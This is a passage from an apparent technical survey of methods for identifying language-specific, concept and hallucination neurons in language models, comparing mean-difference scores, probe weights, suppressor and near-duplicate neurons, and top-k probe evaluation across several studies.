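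Among the neurons that this method assigned to English alone, 63–72% had a negative average activation on English across the three models (Llama-3.1-8B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B). For the other six languages, the corresponding share was at most 9%. In Llama, the English neurons averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages, so they were mostly neurons whose activation drops on English.

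To see what these neurons do, the researchers tried to switch the model's output from one language to another. They set the neurons of the original language to their average for other languages, and the neurons of the new language to their average for that language. A separate classifier checked the language of the output. When they switched from English, the output was in the right language 75% of the time using the English neurons with negative averages, 15% using those with positive averages, and 1% using LAPE's neurons. The number of neurons doesn't explain the gap, because using only as many negative neurons as positive ones gave 76%.

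The order reversed for switches into English, with 71% for the negative neurons, 96% for the positive ones and 97% for LAPE's. That is an easier test, because these models often answer in English anyway. Plausibly, the negative neurons signal "not English", so activating them moves the model out of English. A score that counts positive firing would miss them, even though they worked better for switches out of English.

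Ablation to zero would miss these neurons too. In Llama, setting all 188 English neurons to zero raised the loss on English by only 0.01, because they are already near zero on English text. Setting them to their average for the other languages raised it by 1.47. The size of the change alone can't explain this increase. When the researchers moved randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations, the average loss on the target language rose by about 0.01, compared with 1.20 for the selected neurons.

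Counting positive activations can also fail if a researcher measures them at the wrong point in the MLP. For each neuron, Llama's MLP multiplies a gate value by a second signal. The gate is positive about a quarter of the time, and that share varies by language. The product is positive almost exactly half the time in every layer, and that share barely varies between languages, so LAPE has little difference to detect. When the researchers selected neurons by the product instead of the gate, LAPE and a variant of it lost 74–90% of their selectivity, the ratio of damage on the target language to damage on the others. The overlap method lost 29–37%.

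The overlap method found only 27 Chinese-specific neurons in Llama, and changing them had almost no effect, while changing LAPE's 715 Chinese neurons had a clear effect. Most neurons that separated Chinese from European languages also responded to Japanese, so the overlap method assigned them to both Chinese and Japanese. The top neurons in a ranking for "Chinese" therefore differ greatly from those in a ranking for "Chinese or Japanese".

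Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found LAPE unreliable for programming languages as well. When they silenced the neurons LAPE assigned to JavaScript, Llama-3.1-8B solved 47% of JavaScript problems, up from 41%. Silencing the Python neurons reduced performance on JavaScript much more than on Python. They suggest that elements the languages share, such as loops, distort the entropy.

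Their replacement multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of the loss gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the activation would affect the loss. The problem of scale recurs, this time between concepts. The method assigned 4,656 neurons to Python and 315 to Go, which Yin and colleagues attribute to Python producing stronger activations overall. So the counts are poor evidence that the model uses 15 times as many neurons for Python as for Go.

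### The case for the mean difference

Despite its weaknesses, the mean difference is still useful, mainly because it is fast to compute. It needs one pass through the data and two running averages per neuron, and Antverg and Belinkov point out that the only remaining step is sorting. In the 2023 comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, the mean difference took 0.29 seconds and mutual information took 32 seconds, and their accuracy with one neuron was nearly the same. They recommend the mean difference when an experiment has to be extremely fast.

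Scoring neurons one at a time also needs no training, so the result doesn't depend on a learning rate or a random starting point. A neuron's score stays the same if someone adds or removes other neurons, while a probe weight can change. Because the method doesn't combine neurons, it can't fit a chance pattern spread across thousands of them, as a large probe can.

It isn't immune to luck, however. The random error in a mean difference is proportional to the neuron's standard deviation. With 50 examples per class and a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is

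8 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 1.6

Among 10,000 useless neurons with that spread, the largest difference would typically be about 3.85 standard errors, or 6.2. That is more than A's real difference of 4 and ten times B's. In a small dataset, the top of the ranking may therefore consist mostly of noisy neurons. Standardizing removes this advantage and requires only one more running total per neuron, for the squared activations.

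Results on a related dataset can show whether a ranking is stable. In multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov found that 70 of the 100 neurons with the largest mean differences between singular and plural in Spanish were also in the top 100 for French. Two random sets of 100 would share about 13. The two probe-based rankings were less consistent across languages. The overlap in the mean-difference ranking is encouraging, though a few dimensions with a large scale in every language could produce some of it.

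A better reason to keep the raw scale is that later layers receive the raw activation, not the standardized one. This might explain why Antverg and Belinkov found that the mean difference tended to select neurons that the model used. But *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence from ranking neurons by Wasserstein distance, which measures in raw units how far one distribution must move to become another. If one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, this distance equals the size of the mean difference. Changing the neurons it selected raised the loss on the target language by 0.62, compared with 1.20 for the same number of neurons selected by the overlap method. Wasserstein distance had ranked the neurons with the largest variance first. The two papers examined different models and different kinds of neurons,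 so neither result settles the matter, but a large raw difference is not a dependable sign that the model uses a neuron.

The near-tie between scores in 2023 is also weaker support for the mean difference than it looks, because Gurnee and colleagues had already filtered each layer by mean difference before they compared the scores. That filter would almost certainly have removed a neuron like D, and might have removed one like B, before mutual information was used to score them. Speed also matters less now. Once the activations were available, computing the overlaps for all of the roughly 458,000 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B took about ten seconds on an ordinary processor.

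## Reading importance from a probe's weights

A linear probe trained on a whole layer fits all its weights together, so it can use information that two neurons reveal only in combination. Scoring neurons one at a time misses this information. Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their probe weights in 2018, and Gao and colleagues used weights to select their hallucination neurons in 2025. But a neuron with a large weight may predict nothing alone, and one that predicts very well alone may have a weight of zero.

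### What a weight measures

If one neuron's activation rises by one unit and all the others stay the same, the probe's score rises by that neuron's weight. In logistic regression, the most common linear probe, the score is the logarithm of the odds that the concept is present, so a rise of 0.7 in the score roughly doubles the odds.

A neuron's weight gives the effect on the probe's output of changing that neuron while all the others stay the same. Neurons in a layer receive the same input and many rise and fall together, so one may rarely change alone on real text. The condition also makes each weight depend on which other neurons the probe uses. Adding a second neuron with the same information can halve the first one's weight or reduce it to zero, even though the first neuron's activations haven't changed.

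Weights also depend on units. If a neuron's activations were ten times as large, the probe could make the same predictions with a tenth of the weight. The noisy and steady French neurons show how much this matters. Suppose they vary independently within each class. A linear discriminant probe, which assumes that both classes are normal with the same variances and correlations, then gives each neuron the weight

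w = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ²

Dividing the mean difference by the variance gives a weight of 4/64 = 0.0625 for the noisy neuron and 0.4/0.01 = 40 for the steady one. The steady neuron's weight is therefore 640 times as large, though its d is only eight times as large and its mean difference is a tenth as large. Ranking by mean difference favours neurons with large activations, while ranking by raw weight favours those with small ones. Multiplying each weight by σ removes the units and, in this simple case, gives d.

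Probes with thousands of inputs are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, so that they fit fewer chance patterns. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Both make the scale of each neuron's activations matter more. A neuron with small activations needs a large weight to affect the score, so the penalty reduces its influence more than that of a neuron with large activations. Multiplying each weight by its neuron's standard deviation σ after training doesn't undo this, so it is better to standardize the activations before training.

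### Suppressor neurons

Standardizing doesn't remove a second problem. Let s be +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, with both equally common. Let n be noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, independent of s. Two neurons have the activations

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The noise could come from anything that drives both neurons, such as the length of the text. Because x₂ contains only noise, it predicts the concept no better than chance. The other neuron, x₁, averages +1 on positives and −1 on negatives with a standard deviation of 2, so its d is 1 and its best accuracy is Φ(1/2), or about 69%. But a probe with weights of 1 and −1 computes

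x₁ − x₂ = s + n − n = s

and is always right. The two weights are equal in size, although only one of the neurons carries any information about the concept. The other is a suppressor neuron, which predicts nothing alone but helps the probe by cancelling noise.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) used this example to warn brain researchers, with a heartbeat as the noise. It also gave a case in which the useless sensor gets the larger weight. The class averages differ by 3 on the first sensor and not at all on the second. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. Multiplying each weight by its sensor's standard deviation gives relative weights of 1.01 for the first sensor and 0.77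 for the second. The doubling is therefore due to units, but the useless sensor still looks about three quarters as important as the useful one.

Changing a suppressor's units can make its weight arbitrarily large. If x₂ were n/10 instead of n, it would need a weight of −10 to cancel the same noise, and it would easily rank first. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula. If x₁ = a₁s + d₁n and x₂ = d₂n, the weights that recover s exactly are 1/a₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂), so the suppressor's weight grows as its scale d₂ shrinks.

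Suppressors usually also contain noise of their own. Suppose x₂ has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best probe then gives x₂ half the weight of x₁, with the opposite sign, and is right about 76% of the time. If the standard deviation is 6, the weight of x₂ falls to a tenth of that of x₁, and the probe is right only 70% of the time, barely better than x₁ alone. A suppressor therefore improves a probe substantially only if it closely tracks the noise in an informative neuron.

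Removing a neuron from the probe is a poor way to expose a suppressor, because removing a suppressor also lowers accuracy. In the clean example, setting the weight of x₂ to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%. Shuffling its activations among the examples lowers it further, to 64%, because the probe now subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in x₁. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) derives the same result for a more general version of the example, in which both tests give the suppressor some importance whenever the two inputs' noise is correlated. The tests correctly show that the probe needs x₂, but they can't show that x₂ responds to the concept.

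### Correcting the weights

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction that separates the two roles. Multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ, and divide by the variance of the probe's score:

a = Σw / Var(score)

The matrix has each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between neurons elsewhere. Over all the examples, x₁ has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The score equals s, so its variance is 1. The corrected values are

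a₁ = 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

a₂ = 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weight | 1 | −1 |
| Weight × standard deviation | 2.24 | −2.00 |
| Accuracy alone | 69% | 50% |
| Probe accuracy with this weight set to zero | 50% | 69% |
| Probe accuracy after shuffling this neuron | 50% | 64% |
| Corrected weight | 1 | 0 |

The correction works because Σw gives each neuron's covariance with the probe's score. A weight shows how the probe uses a neuron to extract the signal, while the corrected weight shows how much the neuron's activation varies with the extracted signal. Computing Σw doesn't require building the whole covariance matrix, which would have about 200 billion entries for the roughly 458,000 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. It only requires computing the probe's score for every example and then the covariance of that score with each neuron.

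For a linear discriminant probe, the correction leads back to a familiar score. Let m = μ₁ − μ₀ now be the list of all the neurons' mean differences, and Σ the covariance matrix within the classes. The probe's weights are

w = Σ⁻¹m

and multiplying by Σ gives

Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹m = m

In the example where the useless sensor had twice the weight, the result is 1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42 for the first sensor and −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0 for the second. These values are proportional to the mean differences of 3 and 0. Computing the covariance over all examples instead of within the classes multiplies every value by the same factor, 1 + p(1 − p)mᵀΣ⁻¹m, where p is the share of positives, so the ranking stays the same.

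So a researcher who trains this probe and corrects its weights gets the same ranking they could have computed from two running averages per neuron, without a probe. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such a probe improves prediction but reveals no more about where the signal is than scoring each input separately. The corrected ranking also has the same faults as the mean difference, and would again put the noisy French neuron above the steady one.

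Dividing by each neuron's standard deviation would fix the order of the French neurons, but it changes what the score measures. In 2013, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors with a weak signal, a much stronger distractor and random noise, then correlated several scores with the true signal strength at each sensor. Uncorrected weights reached 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Corrected weights and the plain covariance with the label reached 0.96 or higher. Each sensor's correlation with the label reached 0.87, because it dropped where the distractor overlapped with the signal, even though the signal there was just as strong. Covariance is therefore better for finding where the signal is strong, and correlation is better for finding a single neuron that predicts well.

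The correction depends on the probe being accurate. Suppose a very heavy L2 penalty shrinks the weights in the first example until they are proportional to the mean differences, 2 and 0. These weights correctly give x₂ no importance, but the correction changes them to 5 × 2 = 10 and 4 × 2 = 8. The suppressor, x₂, then looks 80% as important as x₁, because the probe's score depends only on x₁, which is mostly noise, and x₂ contains the same noise. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking the probe's accuracy before interpreting its corrected weights.

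Using the true labels instead of the probe's score avoids this failure. But Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) point out in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that the result then explains the task instead of the classifier. Researchers usually want this when they rank neurons by their response to a concept, but the true labels would be the wrong choice for finding out why a probe fails on some texts.

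### Near-duplicate neurons

Unlike suppressors, which get too much weight for what they predict, duplicate neurons get too little. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and their weights must sum to 1. The L2 penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 if one neuron gets all the weight, but only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if they share it equally. An L2 penalty therefore spreads weight evenly over duplicates, so each of k identical neurons gets 1/k of the total.

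The L1 penalty is 1 for both arrangements, so it does not favor splitting the weight between neurons. Real neurons are never identical, and the probe tends to put the whole weight on whichever one fits the training examples slightly better. Changing a few of those examples can shift the weight to another neuron, which changes the list of selected neurons but hardly affects the probe's predictions.

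Suppose ten near-identical neurons each classify 95% of texts correctly, and a neuron independent of them classifies 80% correctly. After standardizing, their d values are about 3.3 and 1.7. A discriminant probe with a light L2 penalty splits the 3.3 evenly among the ten, so each gets a weight of about 0.33 and ranks below the weaker neuron, whose weight is about 1.7. With a light L1 penalty, one of the ten ranks first and the other nine get zero, the same weight as neurons that have nothing to do with French. A low weight can therefore mean either that a neuron predicts poorly or that other neurons supply the same information.

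The ranking also depends on the strength of the penalty. As an L2 penalty grows, the weights approach the mean differences, and all ten eventually rank above the weaker neuron. Two researchers could therefore train probes on the same data, get similar accuracy and still rank the neurons differently.

Haufe's correction also helps here. It gives all ten neurons nearly the same value, including the nine with a weight of zero, because all ten have nearly the same covariance with the score.

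A high correlation between neurons doesn't distinguish duplicates from suppressors. In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 4/√(5 × 4) = 0.89 and look like near-duplicates, but only x₁ predicts the concept. The simplest check is to measure each neuron's accuracy alone. An L1 penalty leaves out most neurons but doesn't rule out suppressors, because the best small set may include one. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) make this point about neurons in particular in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, though they grant that a sparse model leaves fewer neurons to investigate.

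### How Gao and colleagues selected hallucination neurons

The work on hallucination neurons shows why these properties of weights matter. In December 2025, Gao and colleagues asked each model trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times per question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words that contained the answer, because a phrase like "The answer is" can't be true or false.

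Gao and colleagues used a measure called CETT instead of raw activations. Each MLP neuron adds a vector to the layer's output, equal to its activation times its outgoing weights. CETT is the length of this vector divided by the length of the layer's whole output. Doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves CETT unchanged, which removes one arbitrary difference in units. CETT still varies more for some neurons than for others, so an L1 penalty can favour the more variable neurons unless the researcher also standardizes CETT. CETT also ignores the sign of the activation, because a length can't be negative.

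For every response, the team averaged each neuron's CETT separately over the answer words and the remaining words. The averages over the answer words of false responses were the positive examples. All the others were negatives, including those over the answer words of true responses, so that a neuron that was active whenever the model stated a fact wouldn't separate the classes. The team trained a logistic probe with an L1 penalty on all the neurons and called those with positive weights H-neurons. They chose the penalty strength that gave the highest sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's performance on trivia with the selected neurons suppressed.

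In Gemma 3 4B this left about 35 neurons. Across six models, probes on the selected neurons detected false trivia answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for equal numbers of random neurons. The same probes usually worked on other questions. On questions about things that don't exist, accuracy reached 96.7% in Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, where random neurons gave 50.6%. The probes also predicted false answers in the chat models' base models, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons arise before chat training.

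They wrote that the weights were "directly interpretable" as each neuron's marginal contribution to the log-odds of a hallucination. This is correct if "marginal" means with all other neurons held fixed. But that doesn't mean the selected neurons contain more information about hallucination than the ones the penalty left out. The comparison with random neurons doesn't show this either, because a random set is unlikely to include many near-duplicates of the selected neurons.

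### The re-examination

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used TriviaQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ and web search questions from NQ-Open. In Gemma, the probes had a detection AUC of 0.811 on TriviaQA with nine neurons, 0.974 on BioASQ with eight, and 0.628 on NQ-Open with four. MedGemma's AUCs were lower, at 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612.

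Cavus and colleagues say these results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare an AUC's distance from 0.5 with a difference in accuracy. On TriviaQA, their balanced accuracy was 71.2%, below the 76.9% that Gao and colleagues reported for the same model. Another difference that could matter is that they labeled refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model declined ten times would count as a hallucination.

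They then applied five diagnostics. The first three test whether the probe had picked a few neurons from larger groups of similar ones:

- **Correlation.** They looked for unselected neurons whose correlation with a selected neuron was above 0.7 in size. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had at least one.
- **Stability.** They refitted the probe on five random resamples of the training data and divided the number of neurons that two selections shared by the number in either. The average was 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. For two sets of ten neurons, 0.47 means that they share about six.
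- **Change of penalty.** They refitted the probe with an L2 penalty and took equally many neurons from the top of its ranking. Only one of the ten neurons selected in a repeat run on TriviaQA was among them, two of the eight on BioASQ and none of the four on NQ-Open.

Near-duplicates should behave this way, which explains how the probe could succeed while the list of neurons changed. An L2 penalty pushes members of large groups down the ranking, so the disagreement between penalties doesn't show that the L1 selection was wrong and the L2 ranking right. The diagnostics also can't rule out suppressors, which would correlate with other neurons too. Gao and colleagues kept only positive weights, which would exclude x₂ in the earlier example but not a suppressor whose noise ran in the opposite direction. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight and don't report how well each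 one predicts alone.

The fourth diagnostic compares intervening on the selected neurons with intervening on random neurons from the same layers. On TriviaQA, silencing Gemma's selected neurons lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more than silencing random ones did. Cavus and colleagues report a statistically significant effect (p < 0.001), but their test compared the silenced model with the unmodified one, not with the random control. On BioASQ, silencing MedGemma's selected neurons lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7% (p = 0.026). Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, so more activity in them does not simply mean more false answers.

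Cavus and colleagues nevertheless regard the original causal claim as confirmed, with a smaller effect. That is generous, since they didn't check whether the interventions made the models worse in general. But Gao and colleagues had mainly claimed that the neurons make models too compliant, and trivia accuracy is a poor test of that. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), on medical hallucinations, gives further reason for doubt. Intervening on random neurons changed the measured output by 0.008, and intervening on the selected ones changed it by only 0.0042 more, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096.

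The fifth diagnostic compares the selections across datasets and models. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, which is half of the BioASQ selection and far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three selections.

The probes transferred better than the lists of neurons. The NQ-Open probe reached an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the neurons selected on the two datasets did not overlap. Near-duplicate neurons would also explain this, because different neurons can carry the same signal. However, the probe's balanced accuracy on BioASQ was only 54%, so it ranked the answers roughly correctly but its threshold was wrong for that dataset.

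Probes transfer much worse between more distant tasks. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five models on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and flaws in code. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But they count any wrong answer as a hallucination, including mislabeling the sentiment of a financial sentence, so the probes may have failed to transfer because the tasks had little in common.

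Vaddi and Vaddi also retrained each probe with five random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.467 between the selected sets of neurons, almost the same as the figure Cavus and colleagues got for TriviaQA by resampling. Vaddi and Vaddi took this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a genuine signal. Cavus and colleagues treat anything below 0.7 as a warning, though they describe that cutoff as a practical guideline without a theoretical basis. Both readings are reasonable, because the overlap is far higher than chance would produce but still far too low to support a claim about particular neurons.

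Cavus and colleagues say that their findings "refine rather than refute" the original claim. They think a single fit of the probe finds only some of a larger group of correlated neurons that carries information about hallucination. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is the best candidate for a more specific role. The probe selected it for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and again for BioASQ in MedGemma, but they haven't yet ablated it alone.

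## Testing a ranking with a probe on its top neurons

Different scores produce different rankings, and nobody has a list of the correct neurons to compare them with. Researchers usually test a ranking with a top-k probe, which uses only the k highest-ranked neurons, and take accurate prediction of the concept as evidence that the ranking is good. But the accuracy also depends on the type of probe, the value of k and how much the selected neurons duplicate one another.

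### The procedure

1. Score every neuron on the training data and sort the neurons by score.
2. Keep the top k neurons.
3. Train a new probe on those neurons alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out data, then repeat with other values of k.

The result is a curve of accuracy against k. If it rises steeply and then flattens, a few neurons probably contain most of the information the probe can use. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) used curves like this to study grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 dimensions of multilingual BERT's final layer were enough, and about 10 dimensions were enough in fastText, an older set of word vectors. The paper plotted the best result any part of the selected set had achieved, so its curves could never fall, even if a probe got worse as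 it received more neurons.

Some researchers skip the third step to save time. They train one probe on all the neurons and then set the activations outside the top k to zero, which can make a good neuron look bad. Suppose a layer contains the steady French neuron and an exact copy of it. Both average 0.5 on French texts and 0.1 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe trained on both gives them equal weight, predicts French when their average is above 0.3, and is right for 98% of texts. With the copy set to zero, the remaining neuron has to exceed 0.6 for the probe to predict French. Only 16% of French texts reach that level, so accuracy falls to 58%. A new probe trained on the remaining neuron alone would be right for 98% of texts.

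Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, measured how much retraining the probe for each set of neurons matters in multilingual BERT. They chose the sets at random, so no ranking could affect the result. Their score was the share of uncertainty about the label that the probe removed. It is negative when the probe predicts worse than always giving the overall class proportions. With 50 neurons, setting the other neurons to zero instead of retraining a linear probe gave an average score of −0.18 over 29 combinations of language and attribute. Probes retrained for each set averaged 0.36, but only on six combinations, because retraining took hours instead of minutes. As a compromise, they trained one probe on many random subsets so that its weights would work reasonably well for any of them. It scored 0.21 on the same six combinations.

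### Three rankings and two probes

Retraining doesn't solve the problem that Antverg and Belinkov raised in 2021: a high curve can mean a good ranking or just a good probe. They compared three rankings:

- **LINEAR** ranks neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe, following Dalvi and colleagues.
- **GAUSSIAN** comes from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues and adds neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a probe's predictions.
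- **PROBELESS** ranks neurons by mean difference and requires no probe.

For an attribute with more than two values, LINEAR averages a neuron's absolute weights across the values. The original version took the same number of neurons for each value. If one value had ten important neurons and another had two, the top ten would contain five for each, so three unimportant neurons would rank above five important ones.

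GAUSSIAN chooses neurons one at a time, testing every remaining neuron at each step. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of 768 neurons this way would take more than 37,000 training runs. GAUSSIAN instead uses a probe that fits a normal distribution to each class, with an average for every neuron and a covariance for every pair. Any subset can then be tested using its own averages and covariances, without retraining. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues expected this method to be more robust than ranking by weights, which are sensitive to correlated neurons, differences in variance and the penalty.

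Antverg and Belinkov paired both the LINEAR and the GAUSSIAN probe with seven rankings: the three original rankings, their reversals, which start with the supposedly least important neurons, and a random ranking. They tested all 14 combinations with up to 150 neurons on 156 configurations of multilingual BERT, each consisting of a language, a grammatical attribute and one of three layers. The configurations covered nine languages and 13 attributes, though not every language had every attribute.

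All three rankings were informative. Across the configurations, each probe was significantly more accurate with a ranking in its proper order than with a random one, and more accurate with a random ranking than with a reversed one. However, the accuracy curves fell into three patterns.

In almost half of the configurations, whichever probe was used, every proper ranking beat the random ranking and the random ranking beat every reversed one, as a researcher would hope.

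In the second pattern, the GAUSSIAN probe did so well that the ranking hardly mattered. With enough neurons, it was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the LINEAR probe was with its own ranking. The reversed sets had at most 150 neurons, so they included none of the 618 highest-ranked neurons.

The third pattern was the opposite. As the GAUSSIAN probe received more neurons, its accuracy soon stopped rising and sometimes fell, in some cases below that of always guessing the most common value. The LINEAR probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the GAUSSIAN probe did with its own ranking.

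Someone who tested each ranking only with its own probe would therefore prefer the GAUSSIAN ranking in the second pattern and the LINEAR ranking in the third. In both cases, the curves would differ mostly because the probes differ. XLM-R, another multilingual model, showed the same three patterns.

### Memorization and poor fit

Antverg and Belinkov attribute much of the GAUSSIAN probe's success to memorization. They tested both probes on control tasks that assign each word a random label, and beyond a certain number of neurons the LINEAR probe had the higher control-task selectivity in every configuration. Most part-of-speech configurations followed the second pattern. Many words in that task are common function words, such as pronouns and determiners, so a probe that recognises the word can often predict the right label without information about grammar.

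The GAUSSIAN probe has far more capacity to memorize than a linear probe. With k neurons, it estimates k averages and k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances for each class. For 50 neurons, that is 1,325 numbers per class, while a linear probe for a two-valued attribute has 50 weights and a constant.

Memorization may be only part of the explanation. The GAUSSIAN probe gives each class its own covariances, so it can draw a curved boundary between the classes. It could use a neuron that is strongly positive or strongly negative when the concept is present and near zero otherwise, a pattern that a linear probe handles badly. Stańczak and colleagues think this flexibility is why the GAUSSIAN probe did well on sets of only ten neurons.

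The same flexibility causes trouble when the activations aren't normally distributed. On random sets of neurons, Stańczak and colleagues found that the GAUSSIAN probe was usually more accurate than their own probes, but its average score for uncertainty removed fell from −0.15 with ten neurons to −3.97 with 100 and −413.80 with 500. Extra neurons can't remove information about the label, so the fall must come from the probe, which was extremely confident when it was wrong. A researcher would therefore choose a different probe for the same neurons depending on whether they plotted accuracy or this score.

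### Crossing rankings with probes

The remedy is to test every ranking with every probe. A hypothetical example shows why this works. Each row gives one probe's accuracy with the top 20 neurons of two rankings:

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90% | 93% |
| Probe B | 80% | 84% |

Both probes are more accurate with ranking B than with ranking A, and probe A is about ten points more accurate than probe B with either ranking. Testing each ranking only with its own probe therefore makes ranking A look better, with 90% accuracy against 84% for ranking B.

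In the real experiment, which ranking worked better depended on the number of neurons. With small sets, the LINEAR probe was more accurate using the GAUSSIAN ranking than using its own. Memorization by the GAUSSIAN probe during the test can't explain this, because the test didn't use that probe. With larger sets, the LINEAR probe did better with its own ranking. The PROBELESS ranking gave decent results, but they were usually worse than those of the other two.

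The GAUSSIAN ranking may get worse further down because a neuron is never removed once chosen, and the best single neuron may not belong to the best set of 50. The ranking can also miss informative neurons that the probe models badly, because adding them doesn't improve the probe's predictions. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found this in fastText, where two dimensions were informative about singular and plural in Portuguese but didn't have a joint normal distribution. Their GAUSSIAN probe didn't favour this pair, and they discovered it only by fitting a different kind of distribution.

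Crossing still requires control tasks, because if both probes can memorize the words, both may favour neurons that help to identify words instead of grammar. If the probes disagree about which ranking is better, neither ranking is better in general, and the researcher has to say which probe the claim depends on. Crossing also can't show what the model uses. For example, PROBELESS was usually last in these tests but did best in multilingual BERT when Antverg and Belinkov intervened on the neurons.

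### From one neuron to eight

Gurnee and colleagues kept the probe constant in their 2023 comparison of selection methods. Whichever neurons a method selected, they trained a logistic regression probe on them and measured its F1 score on held-out data. The averages cover more than 100 concepts and seven Pythia models, using the best layer for each combination of concept and model:

| Selection method | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 3 neurons | 8 neurons |
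|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.890 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.886 |
| L1 probe weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.906 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.902 |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.755 |

The mean difference is better than L1 weights for choosing one or two neurons, but worse for choosing three to eight.

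The most likely reason is that the mean difference doesn't account for duplication. Suppose the earlier example has a third neuron besides the steady French neuron and its copy. The third neuron averages 0.3 on French texts and 0.1 on the others, with the same standard deviation of 0.1 and noise independent of theirs. A probe on it alone is right for 84% of texts. The mean difference ranks the steady neuron and its copy first, at 0.4 each, and the third neuron last, at 0.2. A probe on the top two is right for 97.7% of texts, the same as a probe on either one alone. A probe on the steady neuron and the third neuron is right for 98.7%, which is over 40% fewer mistakes. An L1 penalty tends to put most of the weight on one of two near-copies, so it is more likely to select this better pair.

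Ranking neurons by L1 weight is at a disadvantage when the probe uses only one neuron, because the neuron with the largest weight may not be the best predictor on its own and could even be a suppressor neuron.

Optimal sparse probing tries to avoid ranking neurons by searching for the best set of k neurons as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues proposed it partly to answer the criticism that researchers were confusing good rankings with good probes. If the search finishes, it proves that no other set of that size has a lower penalized training loss, but the table reports held-out F1. Gurnee and colleagues also limited the search to one minute, which it often reached, and to the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer. This helps explain how optimal sparse probing could score below L1 weights with eight neurons.

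The other methods chose from the 1,024 neurons per layer that passed the mean-difference filter. This was half of each layer's neurons in Pythia 70M but only a sixteenth in Pythia 6.9B, so the methods may disagree more than the table shows.

Averages can hide disagreement too. With one neuron, the average gap of 0.014 between mean difference and L1 weights could reflect a gap of 0.014 on every concept, or a gap of 0.2 on seven concepts in a hundred and none on the other 93. In the second case, the rankings would conflict seriously on those seven concepts. Two methods can also score equally on a concept while choosing different neurons, because several neurons can predict it equally well. A researcher studying a single concept should therefore repeat the comparison on that concept and list the neurons each method selected.

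The table also shows that the test becomes less informative as k grows. With one neuron, the mean difference beats random selection by 0.259, but with eight the gap is only 0.135, because random neurons each contain a little information that a probe can combine.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, they studied whether Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo models distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They counted each hidden-state dimension in every layer as a neuron, used an L1 penalty to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of them, and retrained a probe on the selected neurons. They compared the results with the average of 30 random sets of the same size. The random sets also predicted grammaticality fairly well, and the selected neurons outperformed them most when the sets were smallest,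 at about ten neurons.

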